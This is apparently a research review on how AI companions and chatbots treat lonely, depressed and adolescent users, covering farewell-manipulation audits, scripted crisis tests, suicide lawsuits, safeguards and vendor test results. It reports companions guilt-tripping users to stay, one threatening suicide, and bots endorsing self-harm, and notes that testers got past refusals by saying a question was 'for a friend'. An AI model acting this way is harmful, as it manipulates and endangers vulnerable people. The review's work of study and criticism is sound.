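All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral farewell, although the largest average gain was only 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the extra writing after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

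The hint was the most effective tactic and the least risky for the company, because it did not make people more inclined to quit. In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas attributed this to people being bad at noticing this form of manipulation. That goes a little too far, since participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but apparently did not mind enough to quit.

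De Freitas and colleagues did not compare lonely or depressed participants with others, and they leave adolescents to future research. The test of the apps also provides no evidence that they treat these groups differently. The simulated user made small talk from a new account or in a fresh conversation, so the apps had almost no information about the user when they used these tactics. Heavy users may still encounter the tactics more often. In logs from Flourish and two other chatbots, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye, but the figure passed 50% in some of the longest conversations.

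De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the tactics came from optimisation, developers' instructions or something else. Flourish, the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, produced no manipulative replies. This fits the view that business incentives matter, but one app is weak evidence. Chai fits that view less well, because its developers trained a reward model in 2023 to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the other five apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the testers talked to popular characters, some of which may be possessive because somebody wrote them that way. Such replies put the same pressure on users whatever their source, but removing them may require changing the character instead of the training.

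### Teenagers in a crisis

The studies above do not include adolescents, so the main evidence about how chatbots treat them comes from adults posing as teenagers. The most carefully controlled of these tests is *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025). One researcher presented 25 popular chatbots with three scenarios, one each about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault, and drug or alcohol use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

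| Failure | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise that the teenager needed more help | 10% | 60% |
| Did not refer the teenager to a specific service | 27% | 89% |
| Response not rated fully appropriate | 17% | 78% |
| Response not rated fully empathetic | 7% | 58% |

The companions did worse even on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. The gap is too wide to be due to chance in a small sample, but each chatbot had only one conversation per scenario, so the results are weak evidence about any single product. The researchers finished the work in July 2025, and many of the products have changed since then. Only nine of the 25 chatbots checked users' ages, and asking for a birth date counted as a check.

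In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten therapy and companion bots with harmful plans from fictional teenagers. One girl said she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the bots supported her, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026). The review also describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed to a chatbot as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful answers 44% of the time. When it refused, the testers often got an answer by claiming the question was for a friend or a presentation.

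Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested companions and general assistants separately. *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025) describes a conversation from the companion test, which covered Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. A researcher posing as a teenage girl told her companion that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. The companion replied that a trip for the two of them sounded like a fun adventure.

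*Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports the second test, which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI over four months in 2025. All four usually responded well when a teenager stated a wish to die outright, and better than earlier versions had. They did worse when the warning signs were spread over a long conversation. They often looked for physical causes, for example treating symptoms of an eating disorder as a stomach complaint. Claude was better than average at connecting the warning signs, though it too began with physical explanations. Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use any of the four for emotional support. It described failures but gave no overall failure rate, so readers cannot tell how often they happened. Its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page discloses that the organisation takes money from the makers of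 some products it rates, although the organisation says it keeps full control over what it publishes.

Tests from 2026 suggest that the crudest failures have become rare in general-purpose models. The non-profit Transluce, which monitors AI systems, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions. Recent chatbots very rarely encouraged suicide directly but still often agreed to write stories or play roles involving the user's own death, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*. Models also still have difficulty with subtle signs. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic in which trained psychologists hold longer conversations with the models. Neither test is specifically about teenagers. In May 2026, Common Sense Media published a test that was designed with young people in mind,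 covering five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges. It rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk but also identified a safer design, according to *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026).

The main objection to all these tests is that they use scripts written by adults instead of real conversations with teenagers. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the text-message service Crisis Text Line, found no study that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. The tests could overstate or understate how often chatbots fail. Testers who keep rephrasing a question until the chatbot answers it will find more failures than most teenagers would meet. But teenagers often hint at suicidal thoughts over days or weeks, and chatbots handle hints worse than plain statements, so short scripts could make chatbots look safer than they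 are.

These tests also do not show that chatbots treat teenagers worse than adults, because their reports do not mention sending the same messages from an adult's account. Researchers could easily make this comparison by rerunning the script and changing only the stated age.

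## Individual cases: court records, clinical reports and users' own accounts

Scripted tests leave out the long conversations that real people in crisis have with chatbots. Families suing AI companies have made excerpts from some of these conversations public, although their lawyers choose the excerpts. The lawsuits give good reason to think a chatbot can make a crisis worse. But in the main rulings so far, courts have decided whether and where the cases may go ahead, not whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

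The number of suits has grown quickly. Frances and Pierre (2026), two psychiatrists, count at least ten by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. These concerned six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. By 1 December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

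### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

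In 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case. One dispute was whether Character.AI is a product, because under strict product liability even a careful maker can owe damages for a defect. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling, which treats the app as a product so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would presumably count as a product defect. A chatbot tuned to be clingy is harder to classify, because the tuning is a design choice but users experience it only through what the chatbot writes.

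Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the suit, reports that the judge also kept Character.AI's two founders in the case and found the allegations against Google sufficient, including the claim that Google actually knew of the harms. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would support a case, so the ruling does not establish what Google knew or why Setzer died.

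No court will now make such findings in this case unless someone reopens it. In January 2026, the defendants settled Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas on undisclosed terms, according to ABC 17 News. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The settlement is poor evidence for or against her claims, because companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones.

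In early 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it filed a lawsuit against Character Technologies. The state claims that the chatbot's human-like design elicits emotional attachment and that weak safeguards exposed minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October.

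### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gradually became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to detect dangerous conversations, stop them and send them to human reviewers, but used it to block requests for copyrighted material and not to end conversations about self-harm.

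According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT refused to answer many of Raine's questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines, people he trusted and other help.

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine's case among them. Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, the most important of which is again whether the chatbot is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. The families argue that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this choice is a defect.

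On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI sought to manipulate users, make them dependent and increase engagement. A claim about misleading promises is probably easier to prove than a claim about a death, because it depends largely on what the company told the public.

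### Plaintiffs with and without earlier illness

Some suits concern people who were already ill. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that when he shared his delusions with ChatGPT, it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Another suit concerns a mentally unwell man who killed someone else and then himself. In a procedural ruling, a federal judge let that case proceed despite OpenAI's argument that it was too similar to one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

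Earlier mental illness can make a person more susceptible to a chatbot that agrees with everything, but it is also another possible explanation for the crisis. Bipolar episodes recur without chatbots, and people in a manic episode often sleep little and write a great deal, so heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the episode as well as a cause. Clinical case reports could help distinguish the two if they recorded when sleep, medication and beliefs changed, and whether the heavy use came before or after. A plaintiff's complaint need not include these details. However, even a careful clinician usually meets the patient after the crisis has begun and has to reconstruct the order of events from memories and chat logs.

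By contrast, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, was healthy and had no history of mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. It says that police found no family or emotional cause. The family alleges that ChatGPT led him unprompted from Stoic philosophy to the idea that life is suffering, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he began to express suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

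If the family is right, a depression screen at sign-up would have missed him, and only his age would have identified him as vulnerable. But a teenager with no diagnosis may still be depressed. Most of the young people who told McBain and colleagues that they sought mental health advice from a chatbot had kept it secret, and a police investigation could miss distress that a boy had hidden from his family. The transcript may show who first raised the idea that life is suffering, but proving the charge of optimisation would require evidence from outside the transcript that OpenAI had trained the model to raise such ideas because they prolong conversations.

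### What the companies knew

According to Ferguson, whether a company exploited its users depends partly on what it knew or should have known. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes that wording from the plaintiffs' press release, not from an OpenAI memo.

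OpenAI admitted that it released the sycophantic update of April 2025 despite some testers' doubts. This is better evidence, since the company had no reason to invent a failure. However, it concerns a later update, not GPT-4o's original release, so it does not confirm the warnings the plaintiffs allege.

The clearest evidence about Character.AI concerns its users' ages. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a notice the states filed in the bankruptcy cites company records showing more than 21.6 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of these belonged to people registered as minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The company therefore knew that about one account in ten was registered to a minor, and the true share was probably higher because children often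 claim to be adults. These figures do not show that the company knew its service was harming minors.

Character.AI planned to auction its platform and users' private chats on 1 December 2026, and Oregon's attorney general objected that the buyer would not be obliged to protect the chats. The Illinois Attorney General notes that they cover users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. A buyer could use them to infer which users are depressed or lonely, even though those users never chose to deal with that company.

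Companies also learn more about the risks with each case. When Raine's family sued OpenAI, the company had not yet published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. By the time Habib died, it had published the estimate and was facing several suits over suicides, so ignorance of the risk is a much weaker defence in the later case.

### How users describe companions

Few users sue over their AI companions, but many more write about them online. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to be by someone aged 13 to 17. The model relied mostly on mentions of age, school or parents. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of the model's "teenager" labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

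The posters said companions gave them comfort, recognition, and a place to explore who they were and rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, companions replacing people, and disruption to their schoolwork and social lives. Some complained that a companion had steered the role-play towards romance or sex against their wishes. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief, so reminders that a chatbot is not human may do little for users who are already attached.

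The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers selected posts by keyword, giving extra points to combinations such as attachment and distress. They also used a model to extract quotations and told it to prioritise dependence and difficulty stopping. A teenager who enjoys a companion for twenty minutes and then easily moves on to something else would rarely appear in such a sample.

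For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats, so the evidence does not depend only on memory. Companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

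The audit of farewells found similar pressure after a few minutes of small talk with a simulated user. The interviews suggest that this pressure can be harsher in an established relationship, where the user has more reason to feel responsible. Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product at the user's expense by using people's impulse to care for a relationship. That is close to the ordinary definition of exploitation. But chats do not show why a companion wrote something, so even a companion's threat of suicide does not prove that engagement optimisation was the cause. The researchers recruited some participants by contacting people who had posted publicly about their companions, so dramatic relationships may be over-represented.

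Other users say that chatbots helped them. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions in which people said they turned to chatbots because the chatbots were always available, did not judge them and could not feel burdened. They used the chatbots to work through emotions and to rehearse difficult conversations they expected to have with other people. In some of the same discussions, people worried about dependence and bad mental health advice. The strongest accounts of help are from the thirty students who wrote that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

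The students' reports should count as evidence that a chatbot can help prevent a suicide if a family's complaint counts as evidence that one can contribute to it. Neither kind of account shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Harm is easier to document, though, because nobody can observe a suicide that did not happen, whereas a death leaves a date and a chat log.

### What Raine's case can prove

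If chat logs are genuine and complete, they can show step by step how a conversation became dangerous, including how a teenager came to confide in ChatGPT, what he disclosed, and which replies discouraged or encouraged him. One such log is enough to refute a claim that the system could never behave that way.

The logs can also show what the system detected. OpenAI cites the 100 or more referrals to help as evidence that its safeguards worked. But if ChatGPT referred Raine to help that often, it repeatedly detected signs of danger, and the conversations still continued. The figure therefore also supports his family's argument that OpenAI could recognise the danger and should have done more than repeat the advice, although it does not show that any employee knew about him.

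Nobody can tell from the logs whether Raine would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT, or if it had ended the conversations. He might have turned to a friend, to another website or to nobody. A jury can still reach a judgement, but only by inferring it from the details of his life.

His case also can't show how often ChatGPT does harm. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year without any influence from chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year, and some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT about their distress. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 800 more or 800 fewer deaths. Either way, tens of thousands of families would be bereaved, and some would find disturbing conversations and sue. Thirty-three lawsuits could therefore have been filed whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk of suicide.

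Even a reliable rate would not establish the cause of any one death. If a certain kind of use raised the risk by half and prevented no deaths, it would have caused a third of the deaths among people who used the chatbot that way (0.5 / 1.5), but the rate alone would not show which ones.

The allegation about optimisation is easier to test. OpenAI could run Raine's messages many times through versions of the model from before and after it was tuned on user approval, and compare how often each version encourages him, refers him to help or ends the conversation. A consistent difference would show that the tuning changed the replies, but not that the changed replies caused his death.

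## Protections built into products, and whether they work

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died. The number of times a safeguard operates is therefore a poor guide to whether it protects anyone. Comparing how users fare with and without the safeguard would be better, but the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish mostly concern their models' replies in tests. Replies in OpenAI's tests have improved a great deal since mid-2025, though not with every release.

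### Ending open-ended chats for minors

Character.AI took the most drastic step by barring users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. It announced the ban on 29 October 2025, to take effect by 25 November. Until then, these users could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The replacement, Stories, lets teenagers choose how a plot develops (TechRadar, *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*).

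A ban stops the long private relationships that worry critics most, but only for teenagers the company recognises as such. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised Character.AI's decision, but that it also raised questions about how the company would verify ages. A ban also gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age than a restricted version does, because those who tell the truth lose the feature they came for.

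Meta has closed its AI characters to teenagers, and Anthropic does not accept users under 18. OpenAI offers minors a restricted version. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to engage in romantic role-play with users known or predicted to be under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

Character.AI's ban gave researchers a natural experiment, because 17-year-olds lost access to the chats while 18-year-olds kept it. Comparing changes in the two groups' loneliness, sleep and use of other chatbots would show whether the ban helped teenagers or just moved them to another app. The company's bankruptcy, in which Oregon's attorney general has challenged the planned auction of users' chats, will probably make such a study harder.

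### When an attached user loses the chatbot

Teenagers reacted to the ban with panic and grief on forums, some because they were losing the only "person" who listened, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study in which adult Replika users reported intense loss when the company's policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended the relationship. Nguyen and colleagues found that a change in a companion's behaviour could hurt users who had become used to its affection. A safety update that makes a companion colder can therefore feel to users like losing part of the companion, even if they can still use it.

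Forum posts and interviews can't show how common these reactions are. Grief also doesn't prove that a ban is wrong, since people grieve for relationships that were bad for them too. Adults in the trial by Zhao and colleagues became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants, but they knew they would get the assistants back, and their position was very different from that of a 14-year-old who confides in a character every night.

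Character.AI gave its teenage users less than four weeks' notice that their chats would end, and its daily limit reduced use gradually for only some of them. A teenager who chatted for four hours a day was cut to two hours at once. One who chatted for 40 minutes would have noticed no change until the limit fell below 40 minutes or the chats ended. A company could instead cut each user's average daily time by a quarter every week. After four weeks, the first teenager would be down to about 76 minutes a day and the second to about 13.

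Someone who chats for ten minutes a night may be just as attached as someone who chats for much longer, so users lose more than time. The Replika accounts suggest that the company should keep the character's manner the same while reducing the time users can chat. It could also announce the final date early, let users keep copies of their chats, and prevent characters from pleading with them to stay. Users who show signs of distress should have a person to talk to before the last day, not just a link to a helpline. A company that has to withdraw a product anyway could randomly assign users to a faster or slower schedule to find out which does less harm.

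### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

ChatGPT can alert parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, if their accounts are linked. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar feature for adults. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then examine the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they agree that there is a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no transcript.

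This procedure deals with some of the problems of automated detection. A human check removes many false alarms, the user has agreed in advance, and the warning lets them speak to the contact first. But OpenAI's launch announcement contains no results. It cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, which supports having close relationships but doesn't establish whether an email from OpenAI would strengthen them.

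The people who most need the feature may be the least able to use it. A very isolated adult may have nobody to nominate, and others turn to a chatbot because they want to keep the matter from the people around them. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI during a mental health crisis, 26% of survey respondents did not want to burden another human. If such users know that ChatGPT may contact a friend, some will tell it less. To evaluate the feature, OpenAI would have to measure how many alerts are correct, how often contacts get in touch with the user, and whether users stop disclosing suicidal thoughts.

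### Breaks and reminders that the chatbot is not human

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use, and it encourages teenagers in particular to take one. This could help someone who has lost track of time, but it probably does less for someone who keeps talking because nobody else is around. The rest of a reply may also work against advice to take a break or see other people. OpenAI published an example of how its model should answer a user who prefers AI to people. The reply says that the user deserves connection with others too, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. A good therapist might ask the same question, but it also invites the user to continue the conversation.

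Another common proposal, which some laws now require, is for chatbots to regularly remind users that they are talking to a chatbot, not a human. Psychiatric Times recommends this without citing evidence that it works. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned companion users to receive such reminders or not, so the arguments for and against them rely on indirect evidence.

Reminders make the most sense for people who might be confused, such as younger adolescents or someone in a psychotic episode. Most attached adults already know they are talking to an AI. One of the Character.AI and Replika users studied by Nguyen and colleagues told the chatbot that venting to an AI was sad "because it feels like I have no one else". A reminder would have repeated what this person already knew and found painful. Other people prefer a chatbot because it isn't human. A respondent in *Seeking Late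 Night Life Lines* wanted "something that doesn't have to hold a burden", and might find a reminder comforting.

A reminder that the chatbot is not human could therefore help some lonely users and hurt others. Until someone tests this, the safest course is probably to say it plainly at the start and whenever a user seems unsure, and not to repeat it on a timer during a crisis. A trial should measure loneliness beforehand and check whether the reminder's effect depends on it.

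### Referral to crisis services

When a user mentions suicide, most general assistants give a helpline number. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that some chatbots do little else because their developers want to avoid liability. It also suggests that a templated referral may reduce people's motivation to seek further help. A teenager who describes their distress for the first time and gets only a phone number may feel dismissed and not try again.

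The paper is a viewpoint article with no data of its own, so this is not an experimental finding. Several of its authors work or worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The paper also cites evidence that points partly the other way. In the survey from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, most people who had used a chatbot in a crisis wanted as much help as possible, including referrals.

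*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, 2026) asked 202 adults with recent mental health concerns, all of whom had used AI for emotional support, to rank possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. They preferred a reply that acknowledged the person's feelings first and then gave crisis resources. But the preference for resources or a hand-off to a human was much weaker among those at higher risk. The score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

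The people for whom companies design referrals therefore seem to value them least. This suggests that a phone number alone is the wrong reply for them. It does not show that referrals fail, because people can dislike something that helps them, and people at high risk may have had bad experiences with helplines.

Chatbots also refer people inconsistently. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) sent eight language models 840 short messages about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity from none to severe. Referrals rose sharply once a message mentioned even a mild symptom, but models differed widely in whether referrals kept rising as symptoms got worse. Mental health first aid, which trains ordinary people to help someone in distress, advises referral mainly when symptoms are severe, last a long time or disrupt daily life.

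Instructing a model to play a fictional character substantially reduced referrals. Benson and colleagues copied some of these characters from Character.AI, choosing ones with more than 100 million chats. The drop in referrals may help explain why companions did so much worse than general assistants when Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in a crisis. A company can train a model to refer people reliably, but much of the benefit can be lost when someone builds a companion on it.

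Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to act more like teachers or religious leaders who have had basic crisis training. Such a chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep supporting the person during the referral, and look for a next step the person can manage, such as practising a call to a crisis line. They limit the proposal to adults and older adolescents. They also say that a companion chatbot that has spent months playing a zany alien friend can't easily become a crisis helper.

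A supportive conversation with AI could also compete with human care. In two experiments with 1,175 people, *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* found that talking to GPT-4 Turbo about a personal challenge reduced people's intention to seek only human therapy. Some may have planned to use both AI and human therapy, so the result doesn't show that they gave up on therapists. Researchers should therefore count how many people reach a human after each kind of reply, as well as ask which reply they liked.

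How a chatbot responds after a user declines a referral also matters. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) codes warm language about continuing the chat, such as "I'm happy to just keep talking", separately from warm language about contacting someone else. Companies could make the same distinction in their own tests, because a chatbot can mention a helpline in every message and still make continuing the chat sound more appealing.

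### Training the model against emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 after consulting more than 170 clinicians. It wrote guides to good and bad replies, trained the model on them, and measured how often replies fell short. OpenAI reported a 65% to 80% reduction in such replies as its main result, but three kinds of grader produced quite different results.

| Kind of conversation | OpenAI's estimate from real traffic: fall in bad replies since August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, difficult cases: fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o | Automated grading, difficult cases: good replies, August to October |
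|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians found a 39% reduction in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than OpenAI's other measures suggest. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* states that August's GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further fall of 65% would leave about 26% of GPT-4o's bad replies (0.75 × 0.35), a total reduction of about 74%.

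Some of the gap may arise because the clinicians judged only difficult cases. Disagreement between clinicians could explain more of it. They reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as they would if each misjudged about 15% of replies at random. With that much error, a true fall in bad replies from 40% to 10% would look like a fall from 43% to 22%, or about half. The model may also have learned to satisfy OpenAI's written guides better than it learned to satisfy clinicians. The replies improved on all three measures, so the direction of the change is fairly secure, but its size is not. OpenAI also chose the cases, wrote the definitions and recruited the clinicians.

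OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard tests. In the most demanding version, a language model plays a user who tries to draw the chatbot into bad behaviour over a long conversation, and a grader checks every reply. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company's report on models released that August, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model ChatGPT used in June.

| Test | June model | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
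|---|---|---|
| Long simulated chats: emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Long simulated chats: self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Users under 18: emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Users under 18: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

The share of bad replies in the self-harm chats tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI acknowledges that the increase was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, because experiments with real users showed no increase in bad replies, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated users are designed to be difficult, so nearly 10% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But the results from real users are reassuring only if OpenAI can detect bad replies in rare and often subtle conversations, which is the hardest part of the problem.

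Later models did better on some of these tests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for under-18s, including emotional reliance. OpenAI built the teenage protections into this model's main training. The smaller GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in the long simulated chats, so it apparently did not reverse the earlier decline in performance on self-harm tests.

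Anthropic's account of its work on users' well-being covers sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changing the instructions the models receive on claude.ai largely fixed this. Because those changes were made in Anthropic's own app, they do not automatically protect users of a companion that another company builds on the same model. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on user well-being.

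None of these tests measures whether users become less dependent. A reply can satisfy every rule about exclusive relationships even when the user is in the fourth hour of conversation that night. OpenAI could find out by giving some users the retrained model a month before others and surveying both groups about loneliness, dependence and time with friends. It already runs experiments of this kind to compare models.

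### Protecting flagged users or everyone

A company can apply each of these measures only to users it identifies as vulnerable, or to everyone. OpenAI bans romantic role-play only for users it believes to be minors, but its rule against encouraging exclusive or dependent relationships covers all ages.

Safer defaults apply to every user, including the many depressed and lonely people whom current detection methods miss and people whose problems haven't started yet. They also require no health profile of the user. Some of these measures may take little away from other adults. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots did not improve mental health on average, so if every chatbot were a little less intimate, most users would probably lose some enjoyment and little else.

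Targeting a measure is easier to justify when it takes away something people value. In the interviews for *It happened to be the perfect thing*, 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health described better moods, healing from loss and improved relationships, and some called it life-changing. They were probably more enthusiastic than the average user, but a strict daily limit for everyone would cut off people like them. Targeted measures can also go almost unnoticed by everyone else. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, and found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

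A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the detector. Suppose that a measure gives each vulnerable user a benefit *B* and costs each other user *C*. A share *p* of users is vulnerable, and the detector finds a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. Targeting is better than doing nothing when

*B*/*C* > *f*(1 − *p*) / (*sp*)

and protecting everyone is better than targeting when

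*B*/*C* > (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *s*)*p*)

The table applies this to the hypothetical age predictor and two of the depression detectors, assuming the detectors would be as accurate on a general chatbot where 10% of users are depressed.

| Detector | Targeting beats doing nothing if *B* is at least | Protecting everyone beats targeting if *B* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Age predictor, 5% minors | 1.1 × *C* | 180 × *C* |
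| Ash's depression model | 3.5 × *C* | 72 × *C* |
| Predictor based on ChatGPT histories | 5.8 × *C* | 12 × *C* |

With a good detector, targeting is the best choice for a wide range of measures, such as blocking sexual role-play, which matters a great deal for minors but deprives adults of something they value. With a weak detector, targeting makes sense for few measures, and a company should usually either protect everyone or leave the measure out. This is probably the case for loneliness, because language predicts it so poorly. If a measure takes nothing away from other users, protecting everyone is better however good the detector is. Removing a companion's guilt appeals at goodbye is one such measure, since hardly anyone would miss them.

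The calculation assumes that the measure helps the vulnerable users it reaches, which may be false for restrictions. The thirty students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts were more likely to be depressed than other users, so a detector used to bar depressed people from companion chatbots would be especially likely to flag people like them. For depressed and lonely adults, it is therefore better to use a flag to add support, such as a more careful model or an offer to contact a friend, than to take the chatbot away.

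## What the law requires for minors and for people in distress

Companies can withdraw protections they adopted voluntarily, so several governments have begun to require some of them. The new laws mostly protect minors and people who mention suicide or self-harm. An adult who is depressed or lonely but not in crisis usually gets little more than a notice that the chatbot is not human.

Sixteen American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and ten of the new laws had specific provisions for minors, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature. California and New York have the most extensive requirements.

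### Crisis rules for users of any age

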